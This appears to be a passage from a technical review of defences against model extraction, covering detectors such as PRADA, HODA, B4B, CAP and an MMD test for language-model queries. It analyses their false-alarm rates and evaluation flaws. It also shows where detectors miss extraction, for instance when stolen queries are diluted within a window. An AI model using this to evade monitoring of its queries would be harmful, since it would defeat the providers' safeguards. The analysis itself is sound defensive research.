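|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no alarm | alarm for clothing and road signs | all caught |
| 0.5 | no alarm | no alarm | all caught |
| 1.0 | no alarm | no alarm | 1 of 3 missed for road signs and house numbers |

At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect accepts both benign groups and still catches every extractor. But when the researchers tested it as an automatic block, they set the threshold at 0.25 and considered only benign clients with familiar classes. Blocking at that threshold reduced the accuracy of one extractor's copy of the road-sign model from 94% to 7%. However, the same threshold had raised an alarm on road-sign clients with held-out classes. A company might well send such images to check whether a German road-sign model would work in another country.

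Readers also can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the table, because the paper reports a single verdict for each group on each dataset. A verdict of "no alarm" is compatible with a rate of 1% or 0.01% across many clients.

Pal and colleagues suggest that when staff find a false alarm, the provider can add the client's images to the autoencoder's training data. This should help if similar clients turn up later, but it does little for the first such client, particularly if the system has already blocked the account.

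### Other detectors from 2019 to 2025

The simplest of the other designs classifies each query on its own, without keeping a record of past queries. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, trained a filter to distinguish a model's own training images from 90,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection that an extractor might use.

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) measures how hard a client's images are for a classifier, using 11 versions of it saved at different stages of training. An image is easy if the early versions give it the same class as the final version, and hard if the predicted class keeps changing until late in training. Images that resemble the training data are often easy, while the extractors' images in these tests rarely were. HODA compares the mix of easy and hard images in a client's first 100 queries with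 the usual mix for benign clients.

In *FDINET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested their detector, FDINet, which compares the model's internal response to each query with its response to typical training images of the same class. A small neural network judges each comparison, and FDINet raises an alarm if it finds too many suspicious queries in a batch. The researchers also ran SEAT, a 2021 detector that looks for many similar queries from one client.

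*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents D-ADD, the newest of these designs. D-ADD groups an account's recent queries by predicted class and compares each group, in the embedding space, with the training images of that class.

| Detector | Tested by | Stand-in for the benign client | Decision unit | False-alarm rate |
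|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet filter | Atli and colleagues | test images from the model's dataset | one query | 1% to 7% on four datasets; 41% to 44% on Caltech |
| SEAT | Yao and colleagues | test images from the model's dataset | batch of 50 or 500 | 0% to 4.4% |
| HODA | Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | test images from the model's dataset; similar photographs from STL-10 | 100 queries from one client | 0.02%; 5.27% with STL-10 |
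| FDINet | Yao and colleagues | test images from the model's dataset | batch of 50 or 500 | 0% to 4.1% for 50; 0% for 500 |
| D-ADD | Mei and colleagues | test images from the model's dataset; similar images from USPS or STL-10 | window of 8 to 256 queries | fixed at 5% for the comparison |

The rates don't rank the detectors, because the decision units differ and so do the datasets.

A small test can also produce no false alarms even when the true rate is above zero. Yao and colleagues report only whole percentages for batches of 500, which suggests that they used about 100 benign batches in each test. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, a test of 100 independent batches would still produce no alarms about one time in 20.

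The same researchers reran PRADA and got far worse results than the original test. They adjusted its threshold to keep false alarms low on validation data, but it still raised an alarm on 9% of benign batches of 500 for road signs, 6% for faces and 1% for skin-cancer images. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the rate was 36% in five of the six runs and 0% in the sixth. This difference is hard to explain, because the runs differed in the extraction method and not in the benign clients. In batches of 50, PRADA raised no alarms, presumably because it needs 100 distances first.

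### A change of dataset or task

HODA's main test produced very few false alarms. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set the threshold using 40% of the test images and simulated 10,000 benign clients from the other 60%, so they avoided testing the threshold on images used to set it. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% would mean that only 2 of the 10,000 clients triggered an alarm.

They then simulated 10,000 more clients with photographs from STL-10, a dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but has pictures from a different source. They removed the tenth class, monkeys, so every image belonged to a class the model had learned. The false-alarm rate still rose to 5.27%, more than 250 times as high as before. According to the researchers, a higher threshold would remove almost all of these false alarms and hardly affect detection. A provider would first have to find out that it had such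 clients to know that it should raise the threshold.

The STL-10 clients also queried a model trained on the 100 classes of another dataset, CIFAR-100. Here the researchers counted them as extractors, on the assumption that only extractors send images from outside a model's training distribution. HODA raised an alarm on all of them, which counted as a 100% detection rate. If a real client sends such images for an honest reason, perhaps to find out how a model handles unfamiliar objects, the alarm is false. The experiment can't measure these false alarms because its definition of a benign client excludes anyone who sends such images.

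The ImageNet filter has a different weakness, which is that it can reject many benign queries when the model's task is broad. It wrongly rejected 1% of benign queries to models for road signs and eye scans, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 7% for bird species. For Caltech, a dataset of 256 kinds of everyday object, it rejected 44%, or 41% when the simulated extractor used a different photo collection. ImageNet contains 42% of Caltech's classes, so benign clients and extractors often sent pictures of the same things. Atli and colleagues judged the filter unsuitable for that model and concluded that it works better for models with specific tasks than for general ones.

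This is close to the problem of wide-ranging clients, but here the breadth comes from the model's intended use. Few clients have a legitimate reason to send holiday photographs to a model that examines retinas. But a client of a general model can send almost anything and still be using it as intended, so a detector has much less evidence for telling attackers from legitimate clients.

### Narrow clients and D-ADD

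In the main table of the D-ADD paper, the "false positive rate" is the share of extraction queries that the detector accepts as benign, because Mei and colleagues treat benign as the positive class. This rate is often 0.00%, which means that the detector misses no extraction when the threshold is set to let 95% of benign cases pass. That threshold fixes the false-alarm rate, in the usual sense, at 5%.

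The score itself responds to breadth in an interesting way. For each class, it measures the squared Fréchet distance between the client's queries and the training images. With only one feature, this is

distance = (μᵣ − μₐ)² + (σᵣ − σₐ)²

where μᵣ and σᵣ are the average and standard deviation of the training images and μₐ and σₐ are those of the account's queries. The full version uses many features and their correlations. Suppose the averages match and σᵣ is 1. An account whose queries are twice as spread out as the training images has a distance of 1, and so does an account whose queries don't vary at all. Either extreme raises the score.

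The total score weights each class by its share of the client's queries, so that clients aren't penalised for using only a few classes, as real clients with narrow interests may well do. Mei and colleagues simulated such clients for a digit model using USPS images of all ten digits, of seven and of three. At the fixed 5% false-alarm rate, D-ADD missed 8.0%, 12.5% and 14.5% of extraction queries respectively. When they replaced the class-by-class comparison with a single comparison of all queries against all training images, the detector performed poorly on clients who used only a few classes. A detector designed on the assumption that every client uses the whole range of a model can thus mistake narrow use for extraction.

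The researchers also tested the complete defence, which gives suspected extractors random answers. The CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on its test images fell from 74.53% to 74.44%, and the other four models lost no accuracy. If the affected images were typical, the fall implies that about 0.12% of benign queries received a random label. The test used only images from each model's own dataset, so it doesn't show how much accuracy clients like those with USPS digits would lose.

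### The 2017 monitor on benign queries

Yao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether benign clients resemble extractors when a monitor estimates how much each client could learn. They adapted Kesarwani and colleagues' information-gain strategy to neural networks. For each client, they trained a proxy model on the client's queries and the answers, and defined the client's extraction status as the percentage of test images on which the proxy agreed with the provider's model.

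Ordinary benign clients had a high status. Clients who used either of two extraction methods based on computer-generated images had a very low one, because a proxy learned little from those images. Any threshold low enough to catch those two methods would therefore have flagged ordinary benign clients too.

This supports the old objection to the monitor, but for a slightly different reason than Juuti and colleagues gave. The benign clients scored highly because their images were typical, like the bank's loan applications, not because they explored unusual regions of the input space.

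The test has limits. Yao and colleagues were comparing the monitor with their own detector. They set no threshold for the monitor, so they report no false-alarm rate for it, and they didn't try the strategy that measures the volume a client's queries enclose. It is also unclear how far the result applies to decision trees, for which Kesarwani and colleagues designed the monitor.

### How much a random draw can represent

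With simulated clients, researchers can send the same queries to several detectors, and anyone with the dataset can repeat the test. Researchers can also change one thing at a time. Replacing CIFAR-10 images with STL-10 images shows the effect of a new source of photographs, and removing seven of the ten digits shows the effect of a client having narrower interests. These effects would be hard to separate in a provider's logs because real clients usually differ in many ways at once.

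But in nearly all of these tests, a benign client's queries are drawn at random from one dataset close to the model's task. Mei and colleagues say the usual choice, test images from the model's own dataset, may be "overly idealized". They also state that their detector assumes benign queries resemble the training data more than extractors' queries do. This assumption is most doubtful for evaluators with large sets of benchmarks, auditors, and applications that pass on requests from many users, and none of the experiments included any of these clients.

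Random draws also make benign clients too much alike. The 10,000 clients in HODA's main CIFAR-10 test drew their queries from the same 6,000 images, so each image appeared in the queries of about 167 clients on average. The clients differed from one another only by chance, and these differences shrink as the number of queries grows.

Suppose that 10% of the images in a dataset are hard, and that a detector raises an alarm when more than 12% of a client's images are hard. Among simulated clients who each send 100 random images from the dataset, the share of hard images has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so false alarms are common. If each client sends 10,000 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points and false alarms almost never occur. But for a real client whose everyday work involves 15% hard images, more queries make a false alarm more likely. An experiment with only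 simulated clients could therefore mislead a researcher into thinking that the detector just needs more queries.

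## Experiments with simulated clients: a penalty that grows with coverage

A detector with a threshold classifies each client as either innocent or suspect. A provider can instead apply a penalty that grows with the evidence, so that a client who looks slightly unusual is penalised only slightly. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) describes an image-encoder defence that increases the penalty with coverage and never raises an alarm.

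Clients of an image encoder send pictures and receive vectors. A typical client has labelled pictures for one task, such as reading house numbers, and trains a small classifier on their vectors. An extractor uses the vectors to train a copy of the encoder. Dubiński and colleagues reason that the house-number client needs only a small part of the embedding space, while an extractor who wants the encoder's general ability needs vectors from all over it. Their defence, B4B, therefore tracks how much of the space each client's vectors cover and adds random noise to the vectors, very little at low coverage and a lot at high coverage.

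Adding the same amount of noise to every client's vectors is simpler but doesn't work well. The researchers tested this with an encoder trained on ImageNet. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hardly affected anyone. With a standard deviation of 10, the accuracy of a benign client's CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 90% to 65%, while the accuracy of a classifier built on a stolen encoder fell from 65% to 36%. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which stronger perturbation does more harm to benign clients, which makes such defences hard to use where quality matters. B4B is designed to avoid this trade-off by giving different clients different amounts of noise.

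### Counting filled buckets

The encoder in the main tests returns 2,048 numbers for each picture. To measure coverage in such a large space, B4B uses locality-sensitive hashing with random projections, which sorts vectors into 4,096 buckets so that similar vectors usually land in the same one. A common version draws 12 random directions through the space and records whether a vector points along or against each one. Each of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations is a bucket.

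A client's coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one of the client's vectors. Additional vectors in the same bucket don't raise coverage, so a client could send a million similar pictures of coins and fill very few buckets. Filled buckets stay filled, so coverage can never fall, as in Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor.

The result depends heavily on the number of buckets. ImageNet pictures filled all 256 buckets after about 50,000 queries, but never filled more than 40% when there were 16,384. The researchers chose 4,096 as a compromise, and ImageNet pictures filled about 80% of those after roughly 100,000 queries. If every bucket were equally likely, about 6,600 queries (4,096 × ln 5) would have been enough to fill 80%, so even very varied photographs fall into some buckets far more often than others.

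### The cost function

B4B converts coverage into noise with an exponential function. If c is the client's coverage, from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the noise is

noise = λ × (e^(ln(α/λ) × c/β) − 1)

The provider chooses the three settings. The noise reaches α when coverage reaches β, and a smaller λ keeps the curve flatter before that point. In the main test λ was 0.000001, α was 1 and β was 0.8. With these values the formula simplifies to

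noise = 0.000001 × (10^(7.5c) − 1)

At 50% coverage, for example, 10^3.75 is about 5,600, so the noise is about 0.006.

| Coverage | Noise |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 76% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 5.6 |

The noise doubles with every four percentage points of coverage. Dubiński and colleagues found that noise of about 0.5 reduced accuracy on their four benign tasks to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. A client can therefore go from 30% to 50% coverage and probably notice no change, but going from 70% to 76% could make the encoder useless.

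### Results for benign clients and extractors

The simulated benign clients used CIFAR-10, STL-10, a dataset of house numbers and a dataset of clothing. After 50,000 queries, each client had filled at most 30% of the buckets and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The extractors sent pictures from ImageNet or from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web.

| Client | Pictures sent | CIFAR-10 accuracy without B4B | CIFAR-10 accuracy with B4B |
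|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Extractor | 50,000 from ImageNet | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Extractor | 100,000 from ImageNet | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Extractor | 100,000 from LAION-5B | 64.9% | 41.0% |

For an extractor, the accuracy is that of a classifier built on the stolen encoder. B4B worked as its designers intended on these clients. Sending twice as many ImageNet pictures improved the copy slightly without the defence, but made it much worse with B4B because the later vectors were so noisy.

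However, the benign result is weak evidence because the penalty was hardly in use. At 30% coverage, the noise is only 0.0002. B4B also transforms each account's vectors differently, so that nobody can simply pool vectors from several accounts. When the researchers applied this transformation without any noise, accuracy was 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and 75.0% on house numbers, the same as with the full defence. The small losses therefore seem to come from the transformation. The test shows that clients with low coverage receive almost no noise, which already follows from the formula.

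(The choice of transformation can matter more to these clients than the noise does. One version, which turns each vector into a string of zeros and ones, lowered accuracy on house numbers from 75% to 68%, and from 71% to 60% with another encoder.)

It is also unclear how much noise ruins a vector. A benign client still reached 65% on CIFAR-10 with constant noise of 10, a level B4B doesn't add until coverage reaches 93%. That result is hard to reconcile with noise of 0.5 being enough to reduce a client to guessing. The extraction results fit 0.5 better. After 50,000 ImageNet queries, B4B's noise was still below 1, yet it had damaged the copy about as much as constant noise of 10 did. The encoder could stop being useful to a benign client at 76% coverage or at a considerably higher level.

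### A client with a general photo library

In the accuracy tests, every benign client had one narrow task and only extractors queried widely, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm to benign clients that query widely.

The broadest benign task was a subset of ImageNet with 118 dog breeds. It filled fewer buckets than the whole of ImageNet but more than CIFAR-10, which is a little surprising because CIFAR-10 includes ships and aeroplanes as well as dogs. Coverage evidently depends on how much detail an encoder can distinguish, as well as on how many subjects a client has. The researchers measured only coverage for this task, not classifier accuracy.

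Breadth also depends on which encoder the client uses. STL-10 was one of the benign tasks for the encoder trained on ImageNet. With a smaller encoder trained on CIFAR-10, STL-10 images filled more buckets than the images of clothing and house numbers that the researchers treated as benign tasks.

Nobody tested a client indexing a general photo library, so the effect on one can only be inferred from the formula and the measured coverage. Suppose a picture agency wants to search 100,000 photographs as varied as ImageNet's by similarity. Its coverage would rise to about 80%, as the extractor's did, and the noise would reach 1, because B4B has no information about why a client wants a vector.

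The damage would depend on the order in which the agency sent its photographs. The first few thousand vectors would be nearly clean and the last ones very noisy. If the agency sent its archive from oldest to newest, its newest pictures would be the hardest to find. Sending them again wouldn't help, because the agency's coverage would still be 80%.

Searching would be a problem even among the early photographs, because the agency has to send a new picture to the encoder to find similar ones, and the new picture's vector would also carry noise of 1. The vectors for any other work on the account would carry the same noise, including those for a narrow task that had run well for months. The agency couldn't move half the library to another account either, since the two accounts would have different transformations and their vectors wouldn't be comparable. The agency might well blame its own software,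 because a noisy vector looks like any other list of 2,048 numbers.

A smaller or more specialised library would receive much less noise. At 60% coverage the noise would be about 0.03, which may do little harm. The penalty is a problem only for benign clients whose coverage approaches an extractor's, and B4B's published tests don't show how many such clients a provider has.

### The deliberately loose setting

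Dubiński and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They call 80% a very loose bound and say they set it well above the 30% they had observed to leave room for more complex tasks. A provider can set the level according to the behaviour it wants to penalise.

They also tried stricter settings. The table gives the noise at 30% coverage and the CIFAR-10 accuracy of both the benign client and a copy trained on 100,000 ImageNet queries.

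| λ | α | β | Noise at 30% coverage | Benign client | Stolen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | | | 0 | 90.4% | 68.1% |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0002 | 90.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 90.0% | 17.7% |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 88.1% | 9.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 90.2% | 10.4% |

Against an extractor with this many queries, the loose setting did nearly as well as the strictest one, so the provider gained little by tightening it. The benign client lost more than two points when β was 0.3 and α was 1. The researchers warn that stricter settings might also harm tasks more complex than CIFAR-10.

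The loose setting works well for clients with moderately broad tasks, such as the dog-breed client. It can't help the picture agency, because the agency and the extractor in the test both had about 80% coverage. Raising β far enough to spare the agency would also spare that extractor.

### Measuring harm when there is no alarm

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes defences that perturb every response from those that start only when a client's queries look suspicious. The second kind has a false-alarm rate, which is the share of benign clients who trigger the defence. Some recent work, such as *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), omits this rate. In that paper, benign clients receive the model's normal answers and malicious clients receive restyled ones, even when both send the same prompt. The design assumes that the provider already knows which clients are malicious.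 A benign client misjudged as malicious would receive the restyled answers.

Under B4B, any client with a filled bucket receives some noise, so in a literal sense its false-alarm rate is 100%, though most of the noise is far too small to matter. An evaluator could count only noise above a certain level as a false alarm, but the rate would then depend on the level chosen.

A better measure is the loss of usefulness as a function of coverage:

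loss(c) = usefulness without the defence − usefulness with it, for benign clients with coverage c

Usefulness should mean success at the client's own task. This could be accuracy for a classifier, or the share of searches that return the right picture in the first ten results for a photo index. The provider would then combine the losses in usefulness with the number of benign clients at each level of coverage.

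The figures below are invented, apart from the noise, which comes from B4B's main settings.

| Coverage | Benign accounts | Noise | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 30% | 900 | below 0.0002 | 0 points |
| 30% to 50% | 60 | 0.0002 to 0.006 | 0 points |
| 50% to 70% | 25 | 0.006 to 0.18 | 4 points |
| 70% to 76% | 10 | 0.18 to 0.5 | 30 points |
| above 76% | 5 | above 0.5 | 60 points |

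The false-alarm rate is 4% if noise above 0.006 counts as a false alarm, and 0.5% if the limit is 0.5. The average loss is only 0.7 points, but 15 clients have lost a large part of what they paid for. A provider should therefore report the whole curve, along with the share of benign clients who lose more than some stated amount. With a limit of 10 points, that share is 1.5% here, assuming that losses are similar within each row. This share can stand in for a false-alarm rate when comparing B4B with an ordinary detector.

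Researchers should also measure the loss separately for early and late answers, since an average over the picture agency's whole index would hide how bad the last part was. They could do all of this with existing data, by building a search index from 100,000 ImageNet vectors, with and without B4B, and counting how many searches still succeed.

### Paying in computing time

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that, instead of adding noise, a provider could charge wide-ranging clients more, delay their answers, or make them reserve disk space or do extra computation. The idea of requiring extra computation comes from an earlier defence that Adam Dziedzic, one of B4B's designers, worked on with other colleagues. That defence, described in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), left every answer exact but made clients solve a puzzle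 before they could read it.

The provider's server sends the client a string of characters, and the client must find an ending that makes the string's hash begin with k zeros in binary. A standard hash function turns any text into an unpredictable number, so the only practical method is trial and error. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check a solution by computing one hash.

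The difficulty depends on how much the answers a client has received so far have revealed. To estimate this, the provider trains a set of models on its own data (50 of them for CIFAR-10) and has them vote on each query. An answer on which nearly all the models agree adds little to the client's "privacy cost", and a split vote adds more. The provider compares the client's total with the total it expects from a legitimate client after the same number of queries. The required time grows exponentially with the gap between the two totals.

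Dziedzic and colleagues assumed that a legitimate client sends random pictures from the model's own dataset, and they adjusted the puzzles so that this client's total time would at most double. The table gives the time in seconds for 9,000 to 24,000 queries.

| Model | Pictures sent | Treated as | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | same dataset | benign | 74 | 84 |
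| Handwritten digits | ImageNet | extraction | 74 | 21,283 |
| House numbers | same dataset | benign | 833 | 859 |
| House numbers | ImageNet | extraction | 833 | 33,413 |
| CIFAR-10 | same dataset | benign | 148 | 182 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | extraction | 148 | 23,921 |

The benign clients waited 3% to 23% longer, well within the limit. But the client who sent CIFAR-100 pictures to the CIFAR-10 model waited more than six and a half hours instead of two and a half minutes, although the privacy cost of those pictures was only 18% higher. A company with an honest reason to send such pictures would face the same wait and, as in Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' test of HODA, would count as an extractor.

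The penalty here grows with disagreement among the provider's models rather than with coverage, so it would fall on different clients. A client who queried widely but kept to typical pictures would probably face only a small penalty. Because the server uses the absolute gap between a client's privacy cost and the benign client's, unusually easy queries can also make the puzzles harder. On handwritten digits, one extractor whose privacy cost was 6% below the benign client's waited 91 seconds, compared with 84 for the benign client.

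The researchers recognised that legitimate clients might differ more than their simulation allowed. They suggested that a provider could set upper and lower bounds on the expected cost instead of comparing everyone with a single baseline. This would help if the provider already knew its wide-ranging clients well enough to set the bounds. They also acknowledged that even doubling the cost is "non-negligible", and that clients with faster hardware would solve the puzzles sooner.

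Still, for a benign client, delay has an advantage over noise. The client can see the delay and complain or decide that the job isn't worth it, and the answers are correct. The harm is also easy to measure as the number of extra hours at each level of privacy cost.

### CAP and language models

CAP applies a coverage-based penalty to language models. Nupur Kulkarni, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic proposed it in *Stealing and Defending the Ends of LLMs* (2026); Boenisch and Dziedzic had also worked on B4B. According to Liu and colleagues, CAP protects prompt-tuned models by perturbing their outputs in a way that takes account of coverage. (In prompt tuning, a provider adapts a language model to a task by training a short series of vectors that precede each input, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.)

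Liu and colleagues report that CAP reduced extractors' accuracy from 86.0–93.6% to 50.9–52.9%. Legitimate clients' accuracy was 78.5–88.2% with CAP, but Liu and colleagues don't give their accuracy without it. If that was similar to the extractors' accuracy without CAP, legitimate clients lost about five to seven points, far more than B4B's benign clients did. This is a rough guess, since the ends of the two ranges may come from different tasks.

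Even an exact figure for the loss would be hard to interpret without knowing the clients' coverage. A loss of six points would be alarming if the clients had narrow tasks and low coverage, because a client that queried more widely would presumably lose more. The same loss would be quite a good result if their coverage was already close to an extractor's. Liu and colleagues also used CAP's coverage score alone as an ordinary detector, with a false-alarm rate of 1.9% or 16.8% depending on the test protocol.

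## Comparing detectors under one protocol

The earlier experiments used different benign clients, decision units and thresholds. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues removed most of these differences by running seven detectors on the same windows of language-model queries and calibrating their thresholds on the same benign traffic.

The researchers' own test, one of the seven, uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It had a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, against 7.3% to 16.8% for the others. Much of that gap comes from how the researchers set the thresholds. None of the benign windows imitated a client with unusual or unusually broad interests.

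### How the discrepancy test works

The detector embeds the queries and compares a window X of m incoming ones with a batch Y of n past benign ones:

MMD²(X, Y) = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

In the main tests, m and n are both 1,500. The similarity function k is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The three terms are the average similarity within the window, the average within the benign batch, and twice the average between the window and the batch.

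A window can score higher because its queries are either narrower or broader than usual. If the average similarity within the benign batch is 0.6, an ordinary window would also have 0.6 within it and 0.6 between it and the batch, so it would score 0. A window about one unfamiliar subject might have 0.8 within it and 0.5 between it and the batch, which gives 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.4. A window that ranges more widely than usual might have 0.4 within it and 0.45 between it and the batch, which gives 0.1.

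Any single benign batch may be slightly unrepresentative by chance, so the detector compares the window with 20 benign batches and averages the results. To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues computed the discrepancy between the two batches in each of 1,000 benign pairs and took the 95th percentile.

The statistic has a property that explains many of the results. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, showed that the squared discrepancy between two distributions is the squared distance between two averages. Each query becomes a point in an abstract space, and the average of these points represents the whole distribution. If a share s of a window comes from some other source and the rest is ordinary traffic, the window's average moves a fraction s of the way towards that source's average. Apart from random error, therefore,

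MMD²(window, benign) = s² × MMD²(other source, benign)

A window with 10% of its queries from elsewhere has one hundredth of the full discrepancy, and a window with 5% has one four-hundredth.

### Fourteen pairs of query sources

Each test pairs a source of extraction queries with a source of benign ones. The extraction queries come from four published methods.

| Extraction method | Extraction queries | Benign queries | Pairs |
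|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Efficient-Med | generated questions that explore medicine | medical queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations | 1 |
| Model-Leeching | questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, inside a prompt template | SQuAD questions without the template | 1 |
| MeaeQ | text derived from Wikipedia articles | tweets labelled for hate speech, news items, and two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) | 4 |
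| BERT-API | two kinds of text derived from Wikipedia articles | SST-2, SQuAD, MNLI (sentence pairs) and BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 8 |

The researchers put 80% of each benign source into a reference pool, which they used for the comparison batches and to set the threshold. They drew 50 benign test windows from the other 20%. They also built 50 windows at each of five extraction levels, with 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the queries coming from the extractor. A window with a low share of extractor queries could represent traffic from many accounts, only a few of which belong to an extractor. The researchers repeated everything with two more random seeds.

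The researchers don't give the size of the pools, but the datasets' papers allow an estimate. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected about 16,000 questions for *BoolQ*, so the held-out 20% has at most 3,200, enough for only two windows of 1,500 without overlap. If the researchers drew each window at random, any two of the 50 shared about 700 questions. The tweets come from the 24,802 that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) labelled for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. Two random windows from the held-out 20% of those would share about 450 tweets.

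The benign windows are therefore far from independent, and an unlucky split of the data can affect all 50 at once.

### Results for the seven detectors

The other six detectors needed some adaptation to score a window of text. For PRADA, Liu and colleagues used the distances between nearest neighbours; for SEAT, the share of query pairs more similar than 99% of benign pairs; and for CAP, the coverage score without perturbing the answers. They trained DATE, an anomaly detector for text, on benign queries. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a query is from the average benign query, giving less weight to directions in which benign queries vary a lot. Pseudo-energy adapts another common score for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

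| Detector | False-alarm rate | Average detection rate | Detection rate at 5% extraction | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 90.5% | 59.0% | 95.1% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 49.3% | 18.9% | 71.0% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 75.4% | 39.7% | 81.4% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 77.5% | 31.7% | 82.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 88.9% | 70.5% | 87.4% |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 78.1% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 60.9% | 26.4% | 72.0% |

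The detection rate is averaged over the five levels of extraction. Balanced accuracy is the average of that rate and the share of benign windows that raise no alarm, so it weights misses and false alarms equally.

This weighting favours detectors that catch a lot of extraction but also flag many benign clients. PRADA has the second-lowest false-alarm rate in the table but the worst balanced accuracy. CAP scores higher even though it raises more than twice as many false alarms. The weighting also makes large practical differences look small. MMD and Mahalanobis differ by less than eight points in balanced accuracy. But if a provider scored 10,000 windows and 10 contained extraction, each would catch about nine of the ten, while MMD would raise about 30 false alarms and Mahalanobis about 1,400.

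Mahalanobis was the most sensitive detector at 5% extraction, catching 70.5% of the windows, followed by MMD and then pseudo-energy. But on the medical queries, it raised an alarm on 33.3% of both the windows with 5% extraction and the benign windows, so its alarms did not help distinguish them. It was clearly the better detector on some other pairs. With news items as the benign traffic, Mahalanobis caught 98.7% of the windows with 5% extraction at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, while MMD caught 28.0% with no false alarms. A provider of a news classifier might reasonably choose Mahalanobis.

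The results for single pairs also show the effect that the shared pools can have. Mahalanobis's rate on the medical queries was 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points across the three seeds. Those figures are only possible if no benign window raised an alarm in two runs and all 50 did in the third. All 50 also raised alarms in one run with SQuAD and one with BoolQ, and the BoolQ run counts twice because two pairs use the same benign windows. The runs in which every window raised an alarm account for about two-thirds of Mahalanobis's average rate of 14.2%, and its rate in the remaining runs averaged about 5%.

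MMD had no run like this. Its 0.3% comes from six alarms in 2,100 windows, or four in 1,500 if each set of benign windows is counted once, and no run had more than two. But there were only 30 distinct runs. If one split in ten caused alarms in most windows, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no such split in 30 independent runs.

### Extractors with less coverage than benign clients

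CAP's score comes closest in this comparison to testing coverage directly. For the main table, Liu and colleagues let the adapted detectors raise an alarm when a score was unusually high or unusually low. For four of these detectors, they also tried a one-sided rule that allows an alarm only in the direction the original designers expected, which for CAP is high coverage.

| Detector | False alarms, one-sided | Average detection, one-sided | False alarms, two-sided | Average detection, two-sided |
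|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 4.1% | 20.9% | 8.6% | 51.3% |
| SEAT | 7.0% | 33.9% | 13.0% | 78.2% |
| CAP | 6.6% | 25.3% | 12.6% | 64.7% |
| DATE | 4.0% | 53.7% | 4.0% | 76.5% |

With the one-sided rule, CAP caught 28.6% of the windows made up entirely of extraction queries, compared with all of them under the two-sided rule. The 28.6% corresponds to four pairs out of fourteen, which suggests that extraction produced unusually high coverage in four pairs and unusually low coverage in the other ten.

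This counts somewhat against the idea that broad querying reveals extractors. In most of these pairs, the extractor seems to have covered less of the embedding space than the benign traffic did, so an alarm based on high coverage alone would have missed most extraction while flagging 6.6% of benign windows. The result may depend on the text sources, since encyclopaedia articles could well be more uniform than film reviews or tweets. It also covers windows of only 1,500 queries, while a coverage detector might follow an account for months.

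The two-sided rule is a poor way to protect benign clients from false alarms. It roughly doubled the false-alarm rate for three of the four detectors, and it would make a client with very narrow interests as suspect as one with very broad ones.

### The older detectors under their original rules

Liu and colleagues also ran the older detectors, keeping their original rules as far as possible. PRADA performed about as well as chance, raising an alarm on 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of extraction streams. SEAT raised an alarm on 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of extracting ones. CAP's coverage score had a much lower false-alarm rate, 1.9%, and a detection rate of 21.4%.

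On images, Juuti and colleagues had measured a false-alarm rate of at most 0.6% for PRADA at the thresholds they recommended, and SEAT's designers had reported less than 0.05% across 13 sets of image queries. Neither figure could be used to predict the rate on text. There is no particular reason to expect sentences to produce the bell curve that PRADA relies on. A set of questions may contain clusters of nearly identical wordings and many questions unlike any other, much like the sequences of road-sign photographs that caused problems for PRADA in its first tests.

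Part of PRADA's increase may come from the change of decision unit. The 0.6% was the share of 50-query chunks that raised an alarm. A stream of 1,500 queries would contain 30 chunks, and if each had an independent 0.6% chance of an alarm, about 17% of benign streams would raise at least one. That is still only about a third of 51.6%.

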